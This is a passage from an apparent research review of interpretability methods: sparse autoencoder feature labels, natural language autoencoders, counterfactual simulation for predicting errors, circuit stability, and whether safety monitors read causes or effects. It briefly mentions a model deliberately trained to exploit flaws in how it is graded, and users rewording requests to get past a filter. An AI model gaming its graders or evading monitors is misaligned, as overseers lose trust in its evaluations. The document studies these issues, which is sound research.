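A miss could mean that the label is wrong, or that the label names the right concept but the feature fails to track it. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. In 92 percent of them, the label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58 percent of the missed sentences.

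When the concept is present, the feature is narrower than its label. One feature labelled "mice" was active on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. In the remaining 42 percent of cases, the concept is absent, and the label covers only part of what activates the feature. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on three versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Cyrillic version. Based on that label, we would expect no activity on any version, so the label was right only for the Cyrillic "miss".

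The miss rates therefore measure how much a feature's activity changes between versions of a sentence, not how often the labels are wrong. The split between the two causes is also rough, because Karne was the only annotator and could see which script each feature had missed.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the fraction of new snippets that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity. In the largest dictionary they studied, with about a million features, 1,347 sampled features had excellent scores for how well a label fitted them. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new snippets, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

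The new snippets were good imitations. Human judges who didn't know where each snippet came from rated 79 percent of those that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83 percent of those that did activate it. So when a feature stayed inactive, the problem was usually with the feature rather than the snippet.

One known cause is that SAE training rewards using few features at a time. A general "math" feature may stay inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature is active instead. Similarly, a harm feature could stay inactive on a request about poison if the dictionary also contained a poison feature.

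Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those of about a million. But Paulo and colleagues found that labels scored better in a dictionary of 131,000 features than in one of 16,000. Choosing a dictionary by its label scores could therefore favor features that are easier to label but fail to activate on more of the text their labels describe.

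These sensitivities are probably too high. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, which removed between half and four fifths of the features in these dictionaries. They also asked for text like the examples, without deliberately varying the language, style or subject.

In early trials, Tian and colleagues showed the language model a feature's label alongside the examples, and the snippets it wrote then activated the feature less often. They suspect that the labels were sometimes too general. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also report that labels tend to be too general. They propose a harder check, which uses sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. For example, if a feature labelled "weapons" responds only to firearms, a sentence about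 knives would expose the mistake, while a random snippet about football would not.

### Choosing a feature on one dataset

A researcher can avoid labels by searching the dictionary for the feature that best separates positive from negative examples. The result is still an activation-based claim about what the feature represents, and it depends on the examples used.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched for features of Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question has an answer. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. On other SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80 percent accurate and a linear probe about 90 percent. They then tested both on four other datasets, including one of equations, some with an undefined variable, and one of questions about the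 age of either a real celebrity or someone with an invented name.

The results varied widely across datasets. In the later of two layers, several features and the probe did well on equations. A few features matched the probe on a dataset similar to SQuAD but did badly on yes/no questions. The probe did badly on celebrities. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

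Heindrich and colleagues also searched the other datasets and, in the earlier layer, found good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities. These differed from the features they had picked using SQuAD. The dictionary therefore contained useful features for each kind of question, but a search on one dataset didn't find them all. This supports the view that varied data matter, although it's also possible that Gemma has no single feature for "this question has an answer".

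### Descriptions written from effects

A feature's activity and its effect often don't match, so a fair comparison of the two kinds of description has to score each on both when the feature is active and what it does.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this for about 12,000 features and neurons in four models. For the input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature is more active, on average, on the first five. In the output test, described earlier, a judge picks one of three sets of texts, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

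"Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions" compares activation-based labels with labels from two other methods. TokenChange intervenes on the feature, and VocabProj, which needs less compute, reads the tokens the feature promotes directly from the model's weights. The activation-based labels usually did better on the input test, and the other two usually did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Describing a feature by its effects therefore tends to make the description less accurate about its inputs, at least when the data hasn't changed.

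Descriptions that combined all three sources mostly scored best on both tests. In Gemma 2, they beat the best single source by 6 to 10 percent. However, a more elaborate activation-based method, which generated several labels and kept the best, scored slightly higher on the input test. The combined descriptions also drew on more evidence than any single source, so some of their advantage may come from the amount of evidence rather than its variety.

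Some of the text Gur-Arieh and colleagues used was new, but they didn't compare accuracy on old and new text, so we can't tell from their results whether either kind of description lost accuracy. TokenChange drew its snippets from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. The input test used sentences that a language model had written to fit each description, so each description was tested on different sentences. The output test used three open prompts such as "I think".

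Their work on "dead" features comes closer. A feature is dead if it never activates on the corpus used to label it, so it can't be labeled from its activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from Gemma 2, identified and described the tokens each one promoted, and built inputs from those tokens and descriptions. These inputs activated 62 percent of the dead features in the model's main stream of activations and 9 percent of those in a component called the MLP.

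Looking at effects has a real advantage here, because it found inputs that the corpus had missed. But the search made up to 1,600 attempts per feature and counted any success. In 73 percent of the successful cases, the input that worked was a single token after the usual start-of-text marker, while sentences written from the description worked in only 12 percent. The promoted tokens were often a useful clue to the inputs, much more so than the descriptions.

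### Scoring the effect in context

Paulo and colleagues score intervention-based descriptions by asking how much easier a description is to guess after reading text produced under the intervention. If $z$ is the description, $i$ a text generated with the feature amplified and $g$ a text generated normally, the score is the average of

$$\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g).$$

A second language model supplies the probabilities. If it gives the description "fruits" a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal text, the difference in log probability is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. A description that fits both texts equally well scores zero.

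For each feature, Paulo and colleagues took 40 prompts of up to 64 tokens from a web corpus, using ten to write the description and 30 to score it. They cut each prompt off at the first token where the feature was active and had the model write up to eight more tokens. This avoids testing a feature only in places where the model would never use it, which is a risk with the prompt "I think". But both sets of prompts came from the same corpus and were chosen the same way.

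Descriptions of real SAE features scored better than descriptions of random directions, and better than real descriptions shuffled between features. These scores were slightly negatively correlated with the activation-based scores, so features that were hard to describe by their inputs tended to be a little easier to describe by their effects. This is a good reason to use both kinds of description, but it doesn't show which kind stays accurate on new text.

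### Descriptions read from the weights

If the trouble with descriptions is that they depend on a sample of text, one solution is to use no text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read a feature's role from the weights alone. Let $w_{enc}$ be the direction that the SAE uses to detect the feature and $w_{dec}$ the direction that the feature adds back to the activation. They compute

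$$\ell_{in} = W_E\,w_{enc}, \qquad \ell_{out} = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(w_{dec}),$$

where $W_E$ holds the vector for each input token and $W_U$ turns a final activation into a score for each possible next token. The largest entries of $\ell_{in}$ are the tokens most likely to activate the feature, and the largest entries of $\ell_{out}$ are those it most directly promotes.

Such a description stays accurate on new text because the weights don't change. But it describes only the feature's direct contribution to the output. Later layers can combine that contribution with other features, as in the earlier example of harm and fiction, so the total effect can vary from prompt to prompt.

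The method also leaves many features without a description. Liu and Deng require the top tokens to be similar to each other both in spelling and in how the model represents their meaning, and the effect to be concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models passed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share passing on the output side rose from almost none in the early layers to more than half in the last. The exact shares depend on the thresholds. Some of the features that didn't pass may affect which earlier tokens later layers attend to, which a list of promoted tokens wouldn't show.

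To check the descriptions, Liu and Deng removed each feature and measured how much the score of its top token changed. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, the change was larger than for a comparison feature with no top tokens in common. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. This is strong evidence that the weights identify real effects. But they tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most strongly, where its direct effect should be easiest to see. They also compared only the size of the changes, so the test doesn't confirm that each feature raised its token's score.

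### Describing one activation at a time

A natural language autoencoder has no fixed labels to carry over to new text. It writes a fresh description of each activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built these systems at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation. They trained both copies to increase

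$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. They first taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries of the text, which gave 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

These descriptions come from activations, but researchers can test them by intervening. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer's description included a plan to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and altering related words, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. With enough steering, the edit worked about half the time, so the description had captured, imperfectly, something that influenced the output.

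The main known error is confabulation, with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reporting that the descriptions make false claims about the text "at a substantial rate". Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description gave the correct subject but named a source the passage never mentioned. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true, so the researchers give these more weight. They could check only claims about the text, so it is unknown whether claims about the model's own reasoning are wrong as often.

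Studies disagree about how training affects these errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in three Claude models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details became more common under the standard training method. They used Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models and their own measure of support, so both results could be right. They also tried rewarding descriptions for distinguishing between distributions of possible activations, which slowed the growth in errors without making the descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced the number of false claims. They found that every measure improves early in training, but long training can make the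 descriptions worse at some auditing tasks.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal itself is the problem. The reconstructor needs a description that identifies the activation, and a false description can do this as well as a true one. For example, a verbalizer might write "mentions a king" whenever a passage concerns Korean history. The reconstructor could learn what this phrase indicates and rebuild the activation very accurately, even if no passage mentioned a king.

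Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the information is in the meaning of the text rather than its exact wording. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a false claim such as "mentions a king" is still false when paraphrased. Better evidence comes from deleting individual claims. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the difference was noisy.

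A false but useful phrase could be especially unreliable on new text, since the two copies would have learned to use it on their training corpus. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report one encouraging case of transfer. They studied a model whose developers had deliberately trained it to exploit known flaws in how models are graded, partly using documents about an invented Oxford study. The autoencoder's training text contained none of these documents, yet its descriptions sometimes named the study. But the autoencoder began as a copy of that model, so it may have started with information about the study. Descriptions from a version trained on a later layer did not mention the general idea of flaws in grading.

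### A direct comparison

Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues, and Liu and Deng all examined what features do. None of them wrote both kinds of description from one source of text and measured how much accuracy each lost on text from another, though the experiment would not be difficult.

A researcher would start with a random sample of features and 40 snippets for each, all from one source. One description would be based on where the feature is active in those snippets. Another would be based on how the model's output changes when the feature is ablated or amplified on the same snippets. A combined description would use activity from 20 snippets and output changes from the other 20, so that it used no more evidence than the others. The same language model would write all three. They would be the same length because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that longer descriptions seemed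 to help on the input test and shorter ones on the output test.

Each description would then get a firing score and an effect score, both on fresh snippets from the original source and on snippets from a new one. The firing score would be the AUROC of a judge that uses the description to tell active snippets from inactive ones, where the inactive snippets include near misses of the kind Ma and colleagues recommend. The effect score would be the probability that the judge can use the description to tell text altered by this feature from text altered by another, with both interventions at the same strength. Random guessing would give 0.5 on either score.

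Some sources of new text test a description better than others. Paulo and colleagues got nearly the same median label scores on two broad corpora, 0.74 and 0.76, so switching between them might be too easy a test. Translations like Karne's would change the form of the text but keep its meaning. Prompts that reverse a familiar link, such as the one between violent words and harmful purposes, would test whether the description had picked the wrong concept.

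The researcher should also write new descriptions using text from the new source. If these score much better on that text than the old ones, the old descriptions were the problem. If they score no better, the feature itself may have no simple meaning in the new text. The researcher should separately count the features that are never active in the new text, since dropping them would hide the worst failures.

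Even a clear result could be easy to misread. Suppose the scores came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Description based on | Firing, old text | Firing, new text | Effect, old text | Effect, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Interventions | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

On new text, the intervention-based description's score for firing drops by only 0.04, against 0.15 for the activation-based one, but it is still less accurate. Its score for effects drops more than the activation-based description's but stays higher. Ranking the descriptions by the size of the drop therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by final score. The final scores matter more to someone who has to use a description on new text.

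The experiment could also test the view that varied data matter most. The researcher would write each kind of description again, using ten snippets from each of four sources, excluding the new source. If activation-based descriptions from four sources beat intervention-based descriptions from one, variety would have mattered more than intervention. If intervention-based descriptions stayed more accurate whether the snippets came from one source or four, that would support the view that causes stay predictive. If the effect scores of intervention-based descriptions fell sharply on every new source, that would support the view that intervention results are local.

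About 2,000 features should be enough to detect a true gap of five percentage points. Suppose each description passes or fails, and the two kinds disagree on 30 percent of features. The standard error of the difference between their pass rates is then about $\sqrt{0.3/2000}$, or 1.2 percentage points. For the difference between their losses, which involves two such comparisons, it is about 1.7 points.

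Scoring six descriptions of each feature on two sources would require 24,000 firing scores. These would cost about $140 at the prices Paulo and colleagues give for an open model. The effect scores would cost more, because the model has to generate new text for every intervention.

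## Whether features the model uses predict its behaviour on shifted inputs

Nobody has compared the two kinds of description in this way, but researchers have tested the idea behind the dispute without using descriptions. If causes stay predictive when the data change, a feature the model uses to produce its answers should predict its behaviour on unfamiliar prompts better than one that merely correlates with that behaviour. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by predicting whether a model's answers were correct.

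### Locating a variable the model uses

In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether a price falls within a range. A program could do this with two true-or-false variables, $P$ for whether the price is above the lower limit and $Q$ for whether it is below the upper limit, and answer yes if both are true. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the source of the task, lists four candidate procedures that all solve it perfectly, so we can't tell from correct answers alone which one a model follows.

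To find out, researchers use distributed alignment search, a form of patching in which they find the directions to patch by training instead of choosing them by hand. Suppose one prompt has a price of 5 and a range from 3 to 8, so $P$ and $Q$ are both true and the answer is yes. Another has a price of 4 and a range from 6 to 9, so $P$ is false, $Q$ is true and the answer is no. Copying only $P$ from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to no, while copying only $Q$ should leave it as yes.

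The patched activation is

$$h_{new} = h_1 + RR^\top(h_2 - h_1),$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations on the two prompts, and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. This replaces the part of $h_1$ that lies along those directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts $R$, with the model's weights frozen, to make the patched model give the program's predicted answer as often as possible. Researchers call its success rate on new pairs the interchange intervention accuracy.

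Huang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs of prompts that Llama 3 8B Instruct had answered correctly. They located $P$ in layers 8 to 10 and $Q$ in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price. The model also seemed to answer no whenever $P$ was false, without using $Q$.

A successful search is evidence that the directions it finds control the answer, but those directions may not represent exactly what the researcher intended. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another. Closer inspection showed that this representation consisted of separate representations of the individual words, which might not work for new words. Joshi and colleagues add that swapping values between inputs tests for a regularity across pairs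 but does not establish what would have happened on any single input.

### Predicting errors from the variable

Counterfactual simulation assumes that if the model has computed $P$ properly on a new prompt, that value should also work in other prompts. The researcher takes a set of prompts that the model answered correctly, patches the new prompt's value of $P$ into each, and checks how often the model gives the answer the program predicts. If it does so in 19 cases out of 20, it has probably computed $P$ normally on the new prompt. If it does so in only 11, its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be wrong. The researcher repeats this for $Q$.

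To know which answer to expect, the researcher needs the variable's value on the new prompt. Huang and colleagues allow the researcher to infer this value from either the prompt or the model's answer. Inferring it from the prompt requires working out at least part of the right answer in advance, so the researcher must know how to solve the task.

Value probing takes less computation because it needs no further interventions once the researcher has located the variable. The researcher trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the located directions, again using only correctly answered prompts. The score for a new prompt is the classifier's confidence. If the classifier assigns a 98 percent probability to $P$ being true, the model has probably computed $P$ normally, while 55 percent suggests that the activation lies between the usual values for true and false.

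### Ten changes to the prompts

Besides price ranges, Huang and colleagues used four tasks: picking the name that appears only once in a sentence, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter. They changed each task's prompts in two ways that should not affect the right answer, such as adding typos or switching to another language. The changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

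On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation had no general advantage. For price ranges, its AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.955 for an ordinary probe trained on the prompt's last token to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions, the best predictor was the model's own confidence in its answer. Counterfactual simulation predicted better than the probe on the altered prompts. When Huang and colleagues swapped the currency symbol, its AUROC fell only to 0.856, while the probe's fell to 0.627.

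Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings. The clearest case was the name task with Chinese names, where it scored 0.997, compared with 0.607 for the last-token probe and 0.767 for confidence.

Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence also grew with the size of the shift. In one version of the country task, the prompt gives two example cities from the same country and then asks about a city somewhere else. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89 percent, almost the same as usual, and both methods scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent and confidence scored 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93. This matches the statistical theory, in which causal predictors help mainly when shifts are large.

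### Separating the feature from the method

Counterfactual simulation differs from the last-token probe both in where it looks and in what it does there. To separate the two, one can compare it with another of Huang and colleagues' baselines, an ordinary probe placed where they had located the causal variable:

| Change to the prompts | Probe on last token | Probe on causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
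|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: new currency symbol | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Names: in Chinese | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Countries: new language | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Countries: new examples | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exam: misleading extra option | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Moving the probe to the causal variable helped in six of the ten settings, by 0.11 on average, and made almost no difference in the other four. Those four are the exam and Harry Potter settings, where the search had located the variable at the last token, so both probes read the same place. These settings therefore can't show whether the choice of place matters. The near-identical scores also suggest that the probe on the causal variable used the whole activation there, not just the directions the search had found.

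Most of the improvement in the country task came from moving the probe, but with the new currency symbol, the misleading option and the reworded question, most of it came from switching to counterfactual simulation. Value probing, which uses the same located directions but does not intervene on the new prompt, scored only 0.611 on Chinese names and 0.652 on the country task with new examples. Much of the advantage in this study therefore comes from intervening on each test input, and attaching an ordinary probe to the located causal variable would often give only part of the benefit.

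A probe on the causal variable did not always work best on new prompts, even though that variable matters on the original ones. In one setting, Huang and colleagues rewrote the name task as a short story followed by a question about who received an object. A probe on background variables, which play no part in the assumed program, scored 0.749, compared with 0.665 for the probe on the causal variable and 0.444 for the last-token probe.

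### What the method needs

Counterfactual simulation works best when researchers know an algorithm for the task. The algorithm for price ranges is simple enough that anyone could run it and get the right answer without predicting the model's mistakes. For the exam questions, Huang and colleagues knew only that the model had to select one of the options. Nobody has a comparable algorithm for deciding whether a request is harmful.

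The researcher also needs a way to extract an answer from the patched model's output. In the price task, the model writes free text, and the score of 0.856 depended on a rule for finding the yes or no in it. A version that used only the probabilities of the first tokens scored 0.624, no better than the last-token probe.

Huang and colleagues chose changes that kept the task the same and made the model less accurate, but would not affect a systematic solution. This is close to the situation in which the invariance argument favours causes. Their results don't cover prompts that require a different procedure.

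Every comparison prompt requires its own run of the model, which takes a lot of computation. With 16 comparison prompts, a 98-token answer, the length they used for price ranges, would take 1,568 passes through the model instead of 98. They tried other models only on the country task, and left out counterfactual simulation for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters, because it would have required too much computation.

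Some features with strong causal effects predict errors poorly. Features with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but this stopped being true as the accuracy approached 1. Some representations in early layers controlled the answer almost perfectly but only weakly predicted whether it was correct. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. For example, a model might represent the price correctly every time and go wrong only when comparing it with the limits.

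### A replication on code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to a less tidy problem. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then said whether each one was correct. The aim was to predict when these verdicts were right. The assumed causal model had a single variable, the verdict itself, which Campos and colleagues located in a six-dimensional subspace at the last token of the prompt. They trained each predictor on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested it on the other two languages. The average AUROCs were:

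| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

On Qwen, the causal methods lost much less accuracy than the ordinary probe when the language changed. Value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 (margin of error 0.021). On gpt-oss, neither causal method significantly outperformed the best alternative.

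Predicting behaviour across benchmarks was harder. Campos and colleagues trained the predictors on competition puzzles and tested them on practical programming tasks. On Qwen, counterfactual simulation scored 0.453 and value probing scored 0.485, both worse than guessing and worse than the model's confidence, which scored 0.552. In the reverse direction, both methods easily beat the ordinary probe but only roughly matched the model's confidence.

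Most of the gain on Qwen came from recognizing programming problems where the model tends to misjudge programs. Among programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62 at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The causal methods also had no advantage at predicting whether the program worked, rather than whether the model's verdict was right.

On Qwen, value probing did as well as intervening on each test input, unlike in Huang and colleagues' study. The choice of directions mattered, however. When the language changed, value probing scored between 0.70 and 0.75 with the learned subspace, but between 0.48 and 0.61 with random subspaces of the same size.

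The two studies' results may differ because of where the variables are in the model. The verdict is at the last token, just before the answer, so patching it may reveal little that a classifier can't read directly. In the price and name tasks, the variables are in early or middle layers, and later layers still have to turn them into an answer. Huang and colleagues' exam task fits this explanation. Its variable was also at the last token, and with the misleading option added, value probing scored 0.774, close to the 0.810 for counterfactual simulation.

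Campos and colleagues found an even larger gap between control and prediction than the one in early layers. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the learned subspace produced the intended verdict 91 to 95 percent of the time, but value probing scored only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random subspaces. Perhaps those layers encode the verdict equally clearly whether it is right or wrong. Or the search, which selects directions for their effect, may have found a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In either case, researchers have to check on held-out data whether a causal feature predicts anything.

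*Legible Failures* (2026) gives a more favourable example, using a probe for errors in which a model mixes up which items in the prompt belong together. Without retraining, the probe kept an average lead of 0.100 over the model's confidence across three kinds of shift in six models. Editing activations according to the probe's output also made all eight models in a related test more accurate, so the probe was probably detecting something that the models use. But comparing the probe with confidence can't show that this is why it kept working under the shifts.

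### Whether circuits hold when the prompt changes

Locating a variable on one set of prompts is useful only if the model uses the same parts on new prompts. Researchers have tested this with circuits, which are small sets of a model's components and connections that reproduce a behaviour when experimenters disable everything else. A circuit's faithfulness is the fraction of the model's behaviour it reproduces, so 1 is an exact match.

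*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on other variants of that task. It uses 32 variants of four simple tasks, with a circuit found for each variant in up to three models. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither, so 63 percent of the 272 transfers succeeded. One task lists which object is in which box and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In another task, continuing a repeated sequence, every circuit transferred.

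Rai and colleagues also looked for circuits on mixtures of tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on arithmetic failed on the box task, with a faithfulness of −0.17, and one found on the box task scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. This suggests that varied data help causal methods too. But the mixed circuit seems to have combined two mechanisms, since nearly all its connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits.

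Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. They found that the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Since a task can have endless templates, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it or reliably predict what steering that circuit will do on a new template. In one case they describe, patching a circuit to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular ones.

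Other changes of wording matter much less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits in models that rate text, then reworded the instructions and traced them again. In one case, the circuits from before and after the rewording overlapped by 74.9 percent, while circuits traced on two halves of the same data overlapped by 65 to 70 percent. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that activations from a circuit for verb agreement mostly work when patched from one sentence template into another. The exception was the simplest template, which could receive activations from the others but not supply them.

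Low overlap between circuits does not prove that a model is doing something different. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five small models, using words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on all the words. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared connections gave at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues varied the words but not the sentence pattern, so their results don't refute Wu and colleagues' conclusion. Still, researchers who find little overlap should test whether each circuit works on the other prompts.

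High overlap can also be misleading. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) studied a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that picks the right name to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". They added sentences that repeated Mary's name, which should defeat the circuit's supposed method of discarding any repeated name. The circuits they found for these prompts included every component of the original and shared 85 to 92 percent of its connections.

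Yet anyone using the original circuit to predict the model's errors on those prompts would have expected far too few. With two extra sentences, the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in log probability, fell from 3.48 to 1.23. The circuit's preference stayed at about 3.1, so its faithfulness rose from 0.895 to 2.586. The circuit's preference held up because Nainani and colleagues had disabled the rest of the model, including the connections through which the repeated name weakens that preference.

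### When the model stops using a circuit

If a model stops using a circuit on a new kind of prompt, that can be a sign that it will fail. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, linked the consistency of a model's circuits across subtasks to how well it generalizes. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, extended this to individual problems. They gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4 percent with digits, 36.4 percent with English words, 17.9 percent with Spanish words and 6.8 percent with Italian words.

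For each model, de Varda and colleagues estimated how much every unit contributed to its answers on the sums in digits, and took the top 1 percent as the circuit. They then estimated how much those units contributed on each sum in words. This requires no labels, only knowing that the model is good at sums in digits. Models relied on the circuit more when they answered correctly, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian among the models where they could measure it.

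A test on Llama 3.1 8B compared how well the model's use of the circuit and two probes trained on sums written in digits predicted whether its answer was right. Circuit use explained at least as much of the variation in correctness as either probe in English, Italian and Spanish, which supports the view that features the model uses are better guides under shift. But the model's uncertainty about its next token, which is much simpler to measure, explained slightly more than circuit use in English and about two to four times as much in Italian and Spanish.

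The circuit was also more useful for predicting failure than success. When a model hardly used it on a sum written in words, the answer was almost always wrong. When the model did use it, the answer was more likely to be right, but was still often wrong.

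## Whether a monitor reads a cause or an effect of what it watches for

Predicting a model's mistakes means predicting what the model will do next. A safety monitor often has a different job, which is to recognize what kind of request a user has made. The causal argument doesn't apply equally to both jobs, because activations sit in the middle of a chain:

$$\text{situation} \to \text{prompt} \to \text{activations} \to \text{output}.$$

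The situation is whatever led the user to write, such as a wish to poison a neighbour's dog or an unfinished crime novel. Using activations to predict a refusal means predicting an effect from its cause, so the invariance argument applies, at least to the complete activations. The argument doesn't cover using the same activations to judge whether the user means harm, because that requires inferring a cause from its effect. This holds even if experiments have shown that the activations control the output.

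### Working back from effect to cause

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call predicting an effect from its cause "causal prediction" and predicting a cause from its effect "anticausal prediction". Their example of an anticausal task is recognizing handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 leads to the movements that produce the image, so a program that names the digit infers a cause from its effect.

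They assume that the mechanism linking cause to effect doesn't depend on how common each cause is. For example, the chance that an intended 7 comes out looking like a 1 is the same whether people write many sevens or few. The reverse relation does depend on how common the causes are, as Bayes' rule shows:

$$P(\text{cause}\mid\text{effect}) = \frac{P(\text{effect}\mid\text{cause})\,P(\text{cause})}{P(\text{effect})}.$$

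If people start writing fewer sevens, an ambiguous image is less likely to be a 7, even though nobody's handwriting has changed.

This suggests estimating $P(\text{effect}\mid\text{cause})$ from the old data and putting the new frequency of each cause into the formula. This repair works only if the frequencies are what changed. If people's handwriting changed, we have to estimate the mechanism again. Schölkopf and colleagues think their assumption is plausible for a mechanism of nature that "does not care what we feed into it", which does not describe a user who rewords a request to get past a filter.

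Paulo and colleagues cited this 2012 paper for the robustness of causal evidence. It supports them on predicting effects, with the caveat that a rule fitted to limited data may still do badly where the new inputs are concentrated. However, it gives a reason to expect problems with recognizing causes.

In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) say that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal, and argue that strong generalization requires more than inverting the mechanism directly. An anticausal model should propose explanations, and a causal model should then check them. A monitor built this way might first flag a request as harmful, then compare how well a harmful purpose and an innocent one would each account for the activations.

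### A feature that fires on chemistry questions

Suppose that a harm feature fires on 90 percent of harmful requests, 30 percent of harmless chemistry questions and 1 percent of other harmless requests. One request in ten is harmful, and a monitor flags every request on which the feature fires. Then a school starts using the model, and chemistry rises from 10 to 50 percent of the harmless requests. For every 1,000 requests, the flags are as follows:

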